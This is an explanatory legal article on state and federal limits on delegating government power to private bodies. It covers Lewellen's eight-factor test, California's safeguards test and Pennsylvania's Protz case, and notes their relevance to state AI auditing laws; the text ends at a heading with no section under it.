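# State Constitutional Limits on Delegating Power to Private Bodies, and What They Mean for State AI Laws

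## What counts as delegating power to a private body, and why state law differs from federal law

Legislatures in the United States often give public tasks to organisations outside government. A state may require registered pharmacists to be graduates of colleges that a private association has accredited, or it may let cotton growers vote on whether all of them must pay for pest control. The federal and state constitutions limit this practice, and lawyers call those limits the private nondelegation doctrine. The best-known state decision is *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), in which the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law on controlling a cotton pest. The doctrine now also matters for artificial intelligence because state bills and laws of 2025 and 2026 give tasks to private auditors, certifiers and standard-setters.

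### Private delegation and its neighbours

A private delegation is a law that lets a person or organisation outside government make, apply or trigger binding legal rules. For example, if the legislature tells the state health department to write hygiene rules for restaurants, it has made a public delegation, which courts usually judge leniently. If it tells the restaurant owners' association to write the rules, and every restaurant must obey them, it has made a private delegation. If the association only drafts rules, which the department may adopt, change or reject, the association is an adviser. A laboratory that the department pays to test kitchen swabs is a contractor, as long as an official decides what to do about the results.

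These arrangements can overlap. If a department adopts an adviser's drafts without reading them, the adviser is close to being the rule-maker. If a failed swab test automatically closes a restaurant's kitchen, the laboratory is applying the law to that restaurant, however its contract describes its role. In a further kind of case, called a "trigger," the legislature writes the rule but private people decide whether it takes effect, as when growers vote to bring a compulsory charge into force.

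A body's label does not settle whether it is private. In *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, gives the example of Amtrak. Congress created the passenger railway as a corporation, but the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government in 1995 and again in 2015, because the government had created it, controlled its board and defined its mission. A delegation to such a body has to pass only the easier test for public delegations.

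### The federal rule: a private body must stay subordinate

*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a federal law on wages and hours in coal mining. The law let the largest producers and the mine workers in each district negotiate agreements that bound the other producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to people whose interests might be opposed to those of others in the same business. The Court held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

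Congress rewrote the scheme, and four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the new version. Boards of producers still proposed minimum coal prices, so the industry's expertise and self-interest still influenced the proposals. But a federal commission now made the decision. It could approve, reject or modify the proposals, and the Court found that the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance".

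*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) set a low standard for how real that decision must be. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and projects the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses those figures to set what each carrier must pay. Challengers said that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court said it is enough that a private body's proposals need "an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given", before they take effect. There were also firmer signs of control in this case, since the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and may revise its projections.

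So federal law requires that an agency have the power to refuse, but how often the agency uses that power matters little. This requirement works well for rules and prices, which the agency can approve before they bind anyone. It is harder to apply to enforcement, where federal courts have split.

The dispute is over a 2020 law in which Congress authorized the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit corporation, to propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety and to enforce them under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not rewrite the Authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them, which fixed the rulemaking half of the problem. *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law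 firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking provisions have upheld them.

The Authority can also investigate, fine people and sue in federal court. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that these powers make the Authority, rather than the FTC, the real enforcer. As the Congressional Research Service explains the ruling, the Authority needs no permission to open a case, and the Act does not let the FTC overrule a decision to investigate or charge. The FTC can reverse a penalty later, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless the FTC or one of its judges suspends it, and someone facing a long case may settle before any official reviews it. The court also rejected a comparison with the securities industry, where private bodies police brokers. FBT Gibbons notes that the federal regulator in that industry can enforce the rules itself, revoke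 the private body's registration and remove its directors.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, relying on two controls the FTC has over the Authority. Anyone the Authority punishes can have an FTC judge, and then possibly the Commission, consider the case afresh. The FTC could also write rules that narrow the Authority's investigations or require it to ask permission before it brings a case. The Department of Justice supports this reasoning with an example in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026). If the Authority watches a video of a race and decides that a jockey struck a horse too often, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, which on this account makes the Authority's finding a recommendation in practice.

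The example may be unusually favorable to the Act. A second reviewer can watch the same race video as the first, but later review cannot undo a search of a stable or a months-long suspension so cleanly. Still, the example may be enough for the question the Sixth Circuit had to answer. The challengers attacked the Act "on its face", so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally, and one valid application would defeat that claim. The court left complaints about particular enforcement cases for later. The two courts therefore disagree about whether later review and an unused power to write rules amount to control, and about how much a challenger has to prove.

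Oklahoma and other challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government and the Authority have asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. On August 28, 2026, the Department of Justice urged the Court to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition in the meantime. The petitions were pending on September 8, when the Congressional Research Service described them. News coverage since then has shown no action by the Court, though a routine order may have gone unreported.

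### What binds the states

Even a Supreme Court ruling in the horseracing cases would leave much of state law unchanged. Article I of the federal Constitution gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", and Articles II and III give executive power to the President and judicial power to the federal courts. Because these articles do not govern how states such as Texas or California divide their own powers, an argument that only federal officers may wield federal power does not apply to a state statute.

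The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process. *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023), by the law professor Alexander Volokh, explains that rules drawn from Articles I to III of the U.S. Constitution apply only to the federal government, while due process applies to government at every level. Due process includes a right to proper procedures and a right not to lose a protected interest at the hands of someone with a financial stake in the outcome.

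That second right sets the federal minimum that state delegations to private bodies must meet. If large chains control the restaurant association in the earlier example, and it writes rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, the rivals have a due process complaint much like that of the small coal producers in 1936. The complaint is weaker if the rule-maker gains nothing by choosing one standard over another. A legislature can often fix the problem by changing how the private body earns its money.

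Volokh goes further and argues that no federal doctrine forbids private delegation as such. On this view, the problems are bias and poor procedure, which can also arise when public officials hold the power. A judge paid from the fines he imposes violates due process, just as a coal company regulating its competitor does. Several federal judges disagree, including Justices Alito and Thomas, who have written that private parties can never exercise federal regulatory authority because the Constitution gives them none. The dispute matters less for state legislatures, because the justices' argument rests on articles of the Constitution that bind only the federal government, and the due process part of *Carter Coal* applies to states on either view.

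Any limit stricter than that floor must come from a state's own constitution. Article II, section 1 of the Texas Constitution is a typical example. It divides government powers among legislative, executive and judicial departments, and bars members of one department from exercising another's powers unless the constitution expressly allows it. Indiana has a similar clause, which *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective* (Weldemariam, 2026) quotes as an example of a strict allocation of powers. *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (Postell and May, 2022) cites a count of thirty-five states with such clauses. Some constitutions also prohibit delegating specific powers, as Arkansas's does with the power to tax.

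Read literally, though, the Texas and Indiana clauses bar officials in one department from exercising another department's powers. A growers' association belongs to none of the three departments, so courts have had to explain why a rule that the executive may not legislate also applies to a trade association. Silver (2022), in *Nondelegation in the States*, calls the underlying idea the sovereignty theory, which holds that self-government requires that only the government exercise government power. Under this theory, a delegation is wrong because it sends power outside the state's government, whether to a private party, another state or sometimes even a city.

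The wording of a state's separation-of-powers clause is also a poor predictor of how strong its nondelegation doctrine is. Postell and May point out that almost all the states with the weakest doctrines also have strict clauses. One has to read a state's cases to learn what it permits.

### Is state doctrine really stricter?

Postell and May think the common claim that state courts police delegations to agencies more strictly than federal courts do is badly overstated. Surveys from the 1990s had put eighteen or twenty states in a "strict" or "strong" group. But many of the cases behind those lists were decades old, and in nine of the eighteen "strict" states the leading decisions had upheld the law in question. Looking almost entirely at cases since 1980, Postell and May found only ten states with a fairly robust nondelegation doctrine, and even in those states courts rarely strike down a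 statute. They describe the doctrine for agencies as "moribund" in most of the country.

They set private delegations apart, however, and here their account points the other way. Many states, they find, examine a grant of power to a private body more strictly than a grant to an agency, and they give a run of cases in which the law fell:

| State | Year | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 1980 | Required pharmacists to hold a degree from a privately accredited college |
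| Kansas | 1995 | Set up a workers' compensation board with members chosen by a business group and a labour federation |
| Texas | 1997 | Let cotton growers propose pest-control zones and impose charges |
| Arkansas | 1999 | Charged rice growers under a scheme similar to Louisiana's |
| Louisiana | 2013 | Let rice growers vote on charges to market the state's rice |
| Pennsylvania | 2017 | Made doctors use a medical association's ratings of injured workers |

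Of these five states, Pennsylvania is among the ten with a robust ordinary doctrine, but Texas, Kansas, Arkansas and Louisiana are not. A state's courts can be lenient about delegations to agencies and strict about delegations to private bodies, as the Texas court openly was in *Lewellen*. The court considered it "axiomatic" that private delegations deserve "a more searching scrutiny" than public ones, and it limited its new eight-factor test to private delegations. Weldemariam reports that the Arkansas Supreme Court struck down another private delegation in 2021, a scheme that let private industry representatives exercise regulatory authority.

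A list of laws that courts struck down doesn't show how often delegation challenges succeed. The Kansas pharmacy decision could mislead readers, because most states uphold occupational licensing schemes against such challenges, as Postell and May acknowledge, even though the schemes often rely on private standards. The Pennsylvania court declined to say that its legislature could never delegate to a private body.

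Silver gives more weight to the doctrine's reach. State courts strike down about ten statutes a year on nondelegation grounds, by a count he cites, while the Supreme Court has struck down none on the ordinary nondelegation ground since 1935. State courts also apply the doctrine where federal courts would not. Some have stopped therapists from deciding custody arrangements. In 1972 the Iowa Supreme Court struck down a rule under which a high-school football player had been suspended, because the school boards had let a statewide athletics association write it. Silver treats all this as one doctrine applied to many recipients of power, while Postell and May see several doctrines sharing a name. The disagreement affects how to count cases more than what to expect for a private body, since both accounts clearly cover private recipients.

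Silver also finds that the test a court recites does little to predict how it will rule. Massachusetts has a demanding formula, yet its highest court rejected at least eighteen challenges after 1973 without striking down any statute. Wisconsin's formula is lenient, but its supreme court relied on nondelegation concerns in 2020 when it set aside a statewide pandemic order. Both examples mostly concern public agencies, so they may not carry over to private bodies. The Massachusetts court may be stricter about private delegations, since the last statute it struck down, in 1973, had let private manufacturers set the prices at which shops could advertise and sell their goods.

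A fair number of states are stricter than federal law about delegating power to private bodies, but rather few are stricter about delegating it to agencies. However, federal law requires an agency to control the private body, while Texas law treats meaningful government review as one of eight considerations. A delegation to a loosely supervised private body could therefore in principle be upheld in Texas if the other considerations favoured it, and a delegation to a closely supervised one could still fail.

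## The Texas test: eight questions about a private body's power

### The cotton growers' foundation

In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen*, the Texas Supreme Court reviewed a 1993 law to fight the boll weevil, an insect that cost Texas cotton growers an estimated $20 million a year. The legislature had a private foundation run the campaign instead of setting up an agency. Under the law, the state's Commissioner of Agriculture could certify a growers' nonprofit, which would then create the foundation. The commissioner certified Texas Cotton Producers, which incorporated the foundation in September 1993 with a nine-member board it had appointed.

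The nonprofit proposed nine zones, and the foundation held votes in six of them. Under the law, growers in a proposed zone voted on whether to join and elected a board member at the same time. They also voted on the maximum charge, or "assessment", that every grower in the zone would have to pay. A measure passed if two-thirds of those voting approved it, or if its supporters farmed more than half of the zone's cotton acreage. Growers did not vote on which eradication programme the foundation would run or how much it would borrow.

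A grower who still owed money ten days after a notice of delinquency had to destroy the crop. If the grower refused and the foundation recommended destruction, the Department of Agriculture had to destroy the crop at the grower's expense, even if the field had no weevils.

Growers in the Lower Rio Grande Valley agreed in October 1994 to pay $18 an acre on irrigated land and $12 on other land. The next year the foundation spent $11.5 million there, against about $2.5 million in assessments. The harvest was about 50,000 bales instead of the expected 420,000. Growers blamed the spraying, which they said had killed the insects that control armyworms. In January 1996 they voted to end the programme, but the foundation kept billing them for the remaining $9 million debt.

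Some of these growers and a group from the High Plains sued, and trial courts ordered the foundation to stop collecting from them. The Supreme Court rejected the growers' arguments that the charge was an illegal tax and treated them unequally, but ruled for them because the legislature had given too much power to a private body.

### From a private body to eight factors

The court admitted that the foundation was hard to classify as public or private. The law exempted it from tax, gave its board members official immunity and called it a "governmental unit" for some lawsuits. But its money did not belong to the state, its board took no oath of office, and growers could not appeal most of its decisions to any official. The court decided the question using a definition from the legal scholar Louis Jaffe, who wrote in 1937 that a delegation is private where "interested groups have been given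 authoritative powers of determination". The court said that elections and government oversight might help justify such a delegation but did not make it public.

The court had two reasons for examining private delegations more strictly than public ones. People outside government may have a financial interest that conflicts with the public's. Voters also lose control over public power when it passes to people who are neither elected nor appointed or employed by a public official. But the court considered many private delegations useful or necessary. Its examples included clergy who perform marriages and the National Electrical Code, which an industry association writes and a number of states adopt.

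An earlier Texas appeals court had asked only whether the legislature's purpose was clear and whether the law protected people from arbitrary power. The Supreme Court found that test "too conclusory" to be much help. Three writers, including Jaffe, had suggested lists of questions, twenty-two in all, and the court condensed them into eight:

1. Does a state agency or another branch of state government meaningfully review the delegate's actions? This weighed against the law. The commissioner made rules on elections and pesticide safety, but could not review the size of the assessments, the total spending or the debt.
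2. Are the people affected adequately represented in the delegate's decisions? This weighed in favour, because growers voted on joining and on the charge. Texas Cotton Producers' appointees had in fact controlled the board for nineteen months. The court disregarded this because it read the law as requiring an elected board.
3. Is the delegate limited to making rules, or does it also apply the law to particular individuals? Against. The foundation collected money from individual growers and carried out its programmes on their land.
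4. Does the delegate have a financial or other personal interest that may conflict with its public function? Against. The board members were cotton growers with a direct financial interest in the programmes.
5. Can the delegate define criminal acts or impose criminal sanctions? The court did not count this factor. Breaking the foundation's rules was a crime, which "strongly suggests an improper private delegation", but the court could have removed the penalties and left the rest of the law standing.
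6. Is the delegation narrow in duration, extent and subject matter? Inconclusive. The law had one narrow purpose but did not cap the programme's cost, and it set few limits on its length.
7. Does the delegate have special qualifications or training for the task? Against, but excused. Nothing guaranteed that elected growers would know how to eradicate weevils, but the court accepted that one body can rarely be both representative and expert.
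8. Has the legislature provided sufficient standards to guide the delegate in its work? Against. The law gave no guidance on how to set assessments or how much to borrow.

The court concluded that the law failed a majority of the eight factors. That is true only if the seventh counts, and the court had just excused that failure. Without the seventh, the law failed four of the eight. The court added that a delegation can be valid without satisfying all eight, and that judges should use the doctrine "sparingly".

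### The disagreement among the justices

Five justices found the delegation invalid and four dissented. Justice John Cornyn, dissenting in *Lewellen*, called the line between public and private "largely fictional". He thought a court should ask whether the legislature has guided a body, public or private, and whether someone can check it, and he thought the foundation met both conditions. The law called for the most economical and least hazardous methods of pest control, and the commissioner had to approve the foundation's programmes. Since the legislature could have imposed the charge without asking anyone, Cornyn saw no constitutional harm in asking the growers first.

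He also worried about how many other laws the test might reach. Texas licensed physician assistants only if they had graduated from privately accredited programmes, and it exempted privately accredited hospitals from licensing inspections. It used the American Medical Association's guide to work out injured workers' benefits, and it let pipeline companies take private land. The Supreme Court's own rules let the American Bar Association approve law schools. The majority replied that it expressed no opinion on the other laws he cited.

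Justice Nathan Hecht, who agreed in a separate opinion that the delegation was invalid, responded to the point about accreditation by arguing that accreditors direct their power at schools and get it from their own members. This is only partly convincing, since a school's accreditation matters to a future physician assistant only because the legislature made it a condition of the licence. But borrowing a judgment that an organisation makes for its own reasons is still different from creating an organisation to govern people. The majority quoted the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who had found that courts were much more likely to uphold a law that relied on private action taken for independent purposes.

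Hecht's best evidence came from the twelve other states that had boll weevil laws. Eleven of them used a private growers' organisation, but in ten of those it only advised a public agency or official. Texas evidently could have fought the weevil without giving a private body so much power.

Hecht called the foundation "little more than a posse" and did not think the referendums excused it. In four of the five zones for which he gave results, a third or fewer of the eligible growers had approved the charge that all of them had to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court had allowed growers to vote on whether to accept rules that the government had written, but Hecht saw the cotton votes as different because growers were deciding what the rule would be. Cornyn answered that turnout had ranged from 35% to 85%, and that the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a federal vote with a turnout of only 25%.

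### Later cases: arbitrators, landowners and a river board

In *Proctor v. Andrews* (1998), the court applied the same factors and upheld the law. The legislature had given the American Arbitration Association and the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service the job of naming "qualified neutral arbitrators" who could hear civil service appeals, and the court counted both bodies as private. Justice James Baker later explained in *FM Properties Operating Co. v. City of Austin* (2000) that those three words were enough guidance because the task was narrow and judging arbitrators' qualifications was these bodies' particular expertise.

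*FM Properties* concerned large tracts of land outside city limits. Texas cities may apply some of their rules in a surrounding belt called the extraterritorial jurisdiction. A 1995 law let owners of at least 500 acres in certain cities' belts declare a "water quality protection zone" and write their own plan for it. The plan had to keep water about as clean as it was before development or capture the first 1.5 inches of rainfall. The city could not enforce any ordinance that conflicted with the owner's plans, including rules on land use and nuisances. All the zones were near Austin. The House Research Organization's *Creation of water quality protection zones* (1995) lists representatives of the developer F.M. Properties as the witnesses supporting the bill.

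The court struck the law down by six votes to three. State environmental officials reviewed the water plans, but Baker found the review too weak. An owner of 1,000 acres or more could start building once the plan was in the county's deed records, and could continue during the officials' review and any appeal of a rejection. On appeal, the officials had the burden of proof. Nobody in government reviewed which city rules the owner chose to escape. Baker wrote that government review and self-interest, the first and fourth factors, weigh heavily whenever a law gives legislative power to "private interested parties".

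The Austin Monitor's *Supreme Court declares City of Austin Victor over FM Properties* reported that "many thousands of acres" were now arguably subject to the city's water rules. Justice Jan Patterson (2000), writing for the Austin appeals court, soon applied the Supreme Court's ruling to two more zones.

The dissenters thought the court should not have applied the eight factors, because the law delegated nothing. Justice Priscilla Owen argued that each owner controlled only the owner's own land, and that complying with the law is different from making it. She said the legislature had taken back a power it had lent to the cities. Landowners far from any city faced no city rules either, and nobody thought they were exercising legislative power. Baker replied that the law did more than deregulate. It gave owners a public duty to protect water and let them write the rules for it, and their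 choices could harm neighbours and people downstream.

This disagreement matters for a newer law, SB 2038 of 2023, which lets landowners leave a city's extraterritorial jurisdiction by petition. An owner who leaves takes on no duty to protect water and writes no plan, so the law looks more like the plain deregulation that Baker distinguished from delegation. But Baker wrote that the owners' power to exempt themselves from city rules "is also a legislative power", and a city challenging SB 2038 can cite that passage. It is hard to reconcile with Baker's statement elsewhere in the opinion that a delegation requires a public duty.

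In *Opinion No. KP-0133*, Attorney General Ken Paxton (2017) treated whether any power had been delegated as a separate first question. A legislator had asked about a proposed board for the upper San Saba River that could order people to use less water in a drought. Paxton said a court would first ask whether the state's environmental commission kept its existing power over water rights. The eight factors would matter only if the board could set policy, fill in the details of the law, make rules or decide when existing laws applied. He did not reach a conclusion because the plan was unfinished and the answer depended on facts he could not determine.

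By then the plan's sponsors had revised it to make the board "a local governmental entity". Paxton noted that when the legislature delegates power to a government body, Texas courts ask only whether it set reasonable standards. Yet the board's membership had hardly changed. If the label were enough, drafters could avoid the eight factors by calling any private board public. *Lewellen* suggests that it is not enough, since the legislature had called the cotton foundation a "governmental unit" and the court still treated it as private. But the river board had a better claim to be public than the foundation did, because county judges, who are elected officials in Texas, would appoint nine of its members.

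| Factor | *Lewellen* (1997) | *FM Properties* (2000) | San Saba plan (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government review | Against | Against | Partly in favour |
| Representation | In favour | Against | Unknown |
| Applying law to individuals | Against | In favour | Against |
| Conflict of interest | Against | Against | Against |
| Criminal powers | Not counted | In favour | In favour |
| Narrowness | Inconclusive | Against | Against |
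| Expertise | Against, but excused | Neutral | In favour |
| Legislative standards | Against | Neutral | Unknown |
| Result | Struck down | Struck down | No verdict |

### How predictable is the test?

Because the test has eight factors and no fixed weights, judges could choose a result first and then use the factors to justify it. Baker wrote that the importance of each factor "will necessarily differ in each case", which gives a legislature little guidance when it drafts a law. Six justices sat in both *Lewellen* and *FM Properties*, and three of them voted differently on the two laws. Hecht and Owen voted against the cotton law but for the water law, while Craig Enoch did the reverse. These differences may have legitimate explanations, since Hecht and Owen thought the water law delegated nothing, and Enoch may have accepted *Lewellen* as settled law.

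A more serious problem is that the justices could score the same facts in opposite ways. State officials had rejected two of the water plans, forty percent by Owen's figures, and she took this as proof that the review was meaningful. Baker thought the result for any single plan was irrelevant, because the court was judging the scheme as the legislature had written it. Cornyn had made a similar complaint in *Lewellen*, where he said the challengers had to show that the law "always operates unconstitutionally". On this point Texas challengers have an easier task than those in the Sixth Circuit's horseracing case, where one valid application was enough to save the law.

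Two factors have nevertheless tracked the results fairly well. In both cases where the court struck a law down, the people given power had money at stake, and officials could not effectively overrule their most important decisions. The arbitration bodies in *Proctor* had a small task and no obvious stake in the appeals. A 1993 appeals court decision, which predates the test, also fits. It upheld the role of an association of car insurers that ran a coverage plan for high-risk drivers. The insurers clearly had money at stake, but Hecht pointed out that they could only propose the plan, and that the state's insurance commissioner had to approve it and also set the rates.

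A private body's self-interest probably won't invalidate a Texas law if an official makes the important decisions, but it probably will if review is weak. *Lewellen* shows that giving the affected people a vote may not save such a law. The other factors are harder to use as a guide. The legislative standards factor counted against the cotton law and was neutral for the water law, yet both were struck down. Four decisions are a small sample, and a drafter who knows that review matters still has to guess how much review a court will consider meaningful.

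### Repairing the boll weevil programme

The Texas Supreme Court announced its decision on April 30, 1997, and the legislature revised the programme in an act dated May 30. The court described the changes when it refused to rehear the case. The act kept the foundation but strengthened the commissioner's oversight of the eradication programmes, which addressed the first factor. It also confirmed the assessments that growers had approved in three zones outside the lawsuits. For the High Plains and the Rio Grande Valley, it confirmed only the assessments that the foundation had already collected, except those paid by the named plaintiffs. The court did not decide whether the new law was valid and left any challenge to the trial courts.

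*Delegations to Private Entities* (2001), an article in a Texas Tech law journal, reviewed the cases that had applied the test. It concluded that the early fears about *Lewellen* were probably overstated, and noted how quickly the legislature had acted so that the programme could continue. The weevil law was fairly easy to repair because one of its main defects was missing oversight, which a legislature can add. The growers' financial interest in cotton would have been harder to remove.

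## How California and other states judge private power and private standards

California courts apply one test to all delegations, public and private, rather than a list like the Lewellen factors. They ask whether the legislature settled the fundamental policy itself and whether safeguards protect people against abuse of the delegated power. The leading statement of this safeguards test comes from a dispute over firefighters' pay.

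### The safeguards test

Residents of Alhambra, a small city next to Los Angeles, petitioned for a vote on an ordinance that would have set a minimum wage for the city's firefighters equal to the average paid by the City and the County of Los Angeles. The city council refused to hold the vote, arguing that the ordinance would let officials elsewhere decide what Alhambra paid.

In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court ruled for the residents by five votes to two. Justice Tobriner wrote that the "fundamental issue" was whether Alhambra should match its neighbours' pay, and that the ordinance settled it, so finding the figure each year only carried out that decision.

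The ordinance gave Los Angeles no guidance on what a fair wage was. Tobriner thought none was needed, because Los Angeles had to pay the same wages itself and had no reason to set them too high. He quoted Kenneth Culp Davis, the scholar the Texas court later relied on in *Lewellen*: "The need is usually not for standards but for safeguards." A safeguard can be a procedure, such as a right of appeal, or an incentive for the outside body to act fairly. The legislature must also choose a body it can expect to do the job reasonably. Tobriner's example was a law that ties salaries to the cost of living as measured by the U.S. Department of Labor.

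Justice Burke, dissenting, pointed out that Los Angeles had about forty times Alhambra's population and a different tax base. He objected that the council would lose control of minimum pay to officials who were not accountable to Alhambra's taxpayers. But the city's voters could still repeal the ordinance, and the council could pay more than the minimum.

The outside bodies in *Kugler* were governments, so the case did not test how far a private body's power may go. But Tobriner wrote that a third party, "whether private or governmental", may help apply a law the legislature has made. He said the court would intervene only if the legislature had totally abdicated its power.

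### When an industry writes its own rules

Two California cases involved the opposite incentives. The first, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1953, concerned a state board that set minimum prices for dry cleaning. Six of its seven members came from the industry. The board was trying to stop a cleaner, Thrift-D-Lux, from charging 69 cents for a service with a minimum price of $1. The court struck the law down, partly because it gave lawmaking power to people with a direct interest in the rules and did not guide their use of it.

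Justice Elkington of the California Court of Appeal applied that reasoning to logging in *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971). San Mateo County had refused a timber company permits to log redwoods, and the company argued that the state's Forest Practice Act left counties no say. The county responded by challenging the Act itself, an argument its lawyers admitted they had not thought of until they were writing their appeal brief.

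Under the Act, a committee of five wrote the logging rules for each forest district. Four members owned timber, and the fifth, from the State Board of Forestry, voted only to break ties. The rules then needed approval from two-thirds of the private timber ownership voting in the district. Finally, they went to the State Board, which could approve or reject them but not write its own.

The court held the rulemaking provisions invalid. The legislature had let timber owners decide whether the law should protect the public from harmful logging, which the court called a "truly fundamental issue". The Act addressed maintaining the timber supply, but it set no standards on erosion, flooding or wildlife. The owners' financial interest made the delegation worse. In 1970 the legislature had added two members of the public to each committee, but the court found no real improvement, because the owners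 still had to approve every rule.

The State Board's power to veto weak rules did not save the Act because the Board could not issue rules of its own when protections were missing. Elkington wrote that without the timber owners' agreement, "no power in California" could impose rules to protect the public from logging abuses. The Fifth Circuit later objected to the original horseracing law for much the same reason.

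*Kugler* and *Bayside Timber* can be reconciled by looking at what the outside body stood to gain. Los Angeles would bear the expense of setting wages too high, but timber owners would save money if they set logging standards too low. Los Angeles was also setting its own workers' pay for its own reasons, whereas the forest committees existed only to make rules under the Act.

These strict decisions are old, and California courts have been lenient in more recent cases about public officials. In SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine?*, Luke Wake complains that the doctrine is "moribund" in the state. Wake is a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which brings cases against broad delegations. His main example is a 2021 decision that upheld a law giving the governor all of the state's police power during an emergency. That case did not involve a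 self-interested private body, so it does little to weaken *Bayside Timber*, but it suggests that a challenger in California needs more than a vaguely worded statute.

### California's express ban on delegating local functions

California's constitution also has a clause specifically about delegating power to private parties. Article XI, section 11(a) forbids the legislature to give a private person or body power over the money, property or improvements of a county or city, or power to levy taxes or "perform municipal functions".

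In *County of Riverside v. Superior Court* (2003), the Supreme Court of California applied the clause to pay disputes. A state law let police and firefighter unions force a local government into binding arbitration. Each side named an arbitrator, those two chose a third, and the panel picked one side's final offer. When Riverside County and its probation staff's union reached an impasse in 2001, the county refused to arbitrate. The court sided with the county because the panel could make the county spend more than it wished, and because setting county employees' pay was a municipal function. The law also violated a separate clause that lets counties set that pay.

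The union argued that the arbitrators became a public body once the law gave them public power. The court answered that the clause would then never apply, since every delegation would turn its recipient into a public body. "Section 11, subdivision (a), is not self-canceling," the court wrote. That reasoning would also make it harder for a drafter to avoid the clause by calling a private board public.

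The ban covers county and city money and municipal functions, not delegations of state functions. Its purpose is to protect local governments from the state. California courts had already read an earlier version as covering only "purely local matters", and in 1971 the court relied on that reading to uphold a regional planning agency for Lake Tahoe, which crosses county lines. The court in *County of Riverside* also noted that a county may choose arbitration for itself, because the clause restricts only the legislature. A statewide law that gives a private body a role in a statewide programme therefore has to pass the safeguards test, but usually does not fall under the ban.

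### Laws that adopt standards nobody has written yet

Legislatures often borrow technical standards from outside bodies. If a law adopts the 2020 edition of an electrical code, lawmakers can read what they are adopting. But some laws adopt a code "as amended from time to time", which lets the body that writes it change legal duties later without another vote. This practice, called dynamic incorporation, keeps the law up to date but can give that body lawmaking power it may not have sought.

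Pennsylvania's leading case arose after Mary Ann Protz, a school district employee, hurt her knee in 2007 and received workers' compensation for total disability. State law let her employer have a doctor rate her impairment using "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association (AMA). The doctor rated her at 10%, and any rating below 50% meant that she counted as partially disabled and could draw benefits for at most 500 more weeks.

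When the legislature passed this provision in 1996, the current guide was the fourth edition. The AMA published a fifth in 2001 and a sixth in 2008. The doctor used the sixth, which no legislator had voted on and no state agency had to approve.

Justice Wecht, writing for the majority in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), held that the statute gave away legislative power. Pennsylvania requires the legislature to make the basic policy choices and to include standards that restrain whoever carries them out. Wecht found neither in the statute. It allowed the AMA to write a formula that put nearly every worker above 50%, or nearly none, and to revise the guide as often or as rarely as it chose. It also did not require the AMA to hold hearings, take public comments or give reasons that a court could review.

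The court said good conduct was "no antidote", because the constitution limits what the legislature may delegate regardless of how the recipient behaves. It did not accuse the AMA of misusing its position.

Judge Robert Simpson, dissenting in the lower court, made reasonable arguments for upholding the law. He said legislators could not be expected to keep rewriting medical criteria. He thought they could rely on a respected independent authority, and he cited a 1996 decision in which New Mexico's highest court upheld a similar law. He also stressed that a doctor licensed in Pennsylvania did each evaluation. Wecht replied that the doctor had to follow the AMA's method and so could not restrain the AMA.

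Wecht also thought better drafting might not let a state control the guide's content. Forty-four states used or recommended the guide, so the AMA was unlikely to take instructions from one of them, and the First Amendment limits a state's power to tell a private organisation what to publish. On this view, a legislature can control a borrowed standard only by deciding whether to adopt each new version after it is published. The concurring opinion in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* did not rule this out. It agreed that the law could not adopt future medical texts "at least in the absence of" continuing review by the legislature or an agency.

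The *Protz* majority said the law would have failed even if the AMA were a government body. In their 2023 article *Nondelegation in Pennsylvania*, Wecht and his law clerk, McIntyre, write that the court assumed without deciding that the same test covers public and private delegations. They also deny that Pennsylvania's doctrine is especially strict, and attribute its two recent invalidations to coincidence. The one besides *Protz*, in 2016, concerned a public commission that could suspend parts of the state's school code.

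### How Pennsylvania repaired its law

The court struck down the whole section on impairment ratings, even though the Act had a clause meant to save its valid parts, as WorkCompWriter reported in *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of "Most Recent" AMA Guides* (2017). Sixteen months later the legislature replaced the section with Act 111 of 2018, which named the second printing of the sixth edition of the AMA Guides and lowered the threshold for total disability from 50% to 35%.

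Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court upheld the new law in 2019, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed in 2020. Challenges have continued, and Judge McCullough rejected one on August 31, 2026, in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*. The claimant, whom a doctor had rated at 5%, complained that a fixed edition would become outdated. McCullough followed the earlier rulings that a legislature may adopt existing standards as its own because it then makes the policy choice itself.

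The legislature's fix, Act 111, did little to help someone in Protz's position. It adopted the same edition of the guide that her doctor had used, and her 10% rating would be far below the new threshold too. The legislature did not have to show that the guide was good medicine, only choose a text that already existed. But the law now stays with that text until legislators act again, which is the problem that dynamic incorporation was supposed to avoid.

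### California's cancer list

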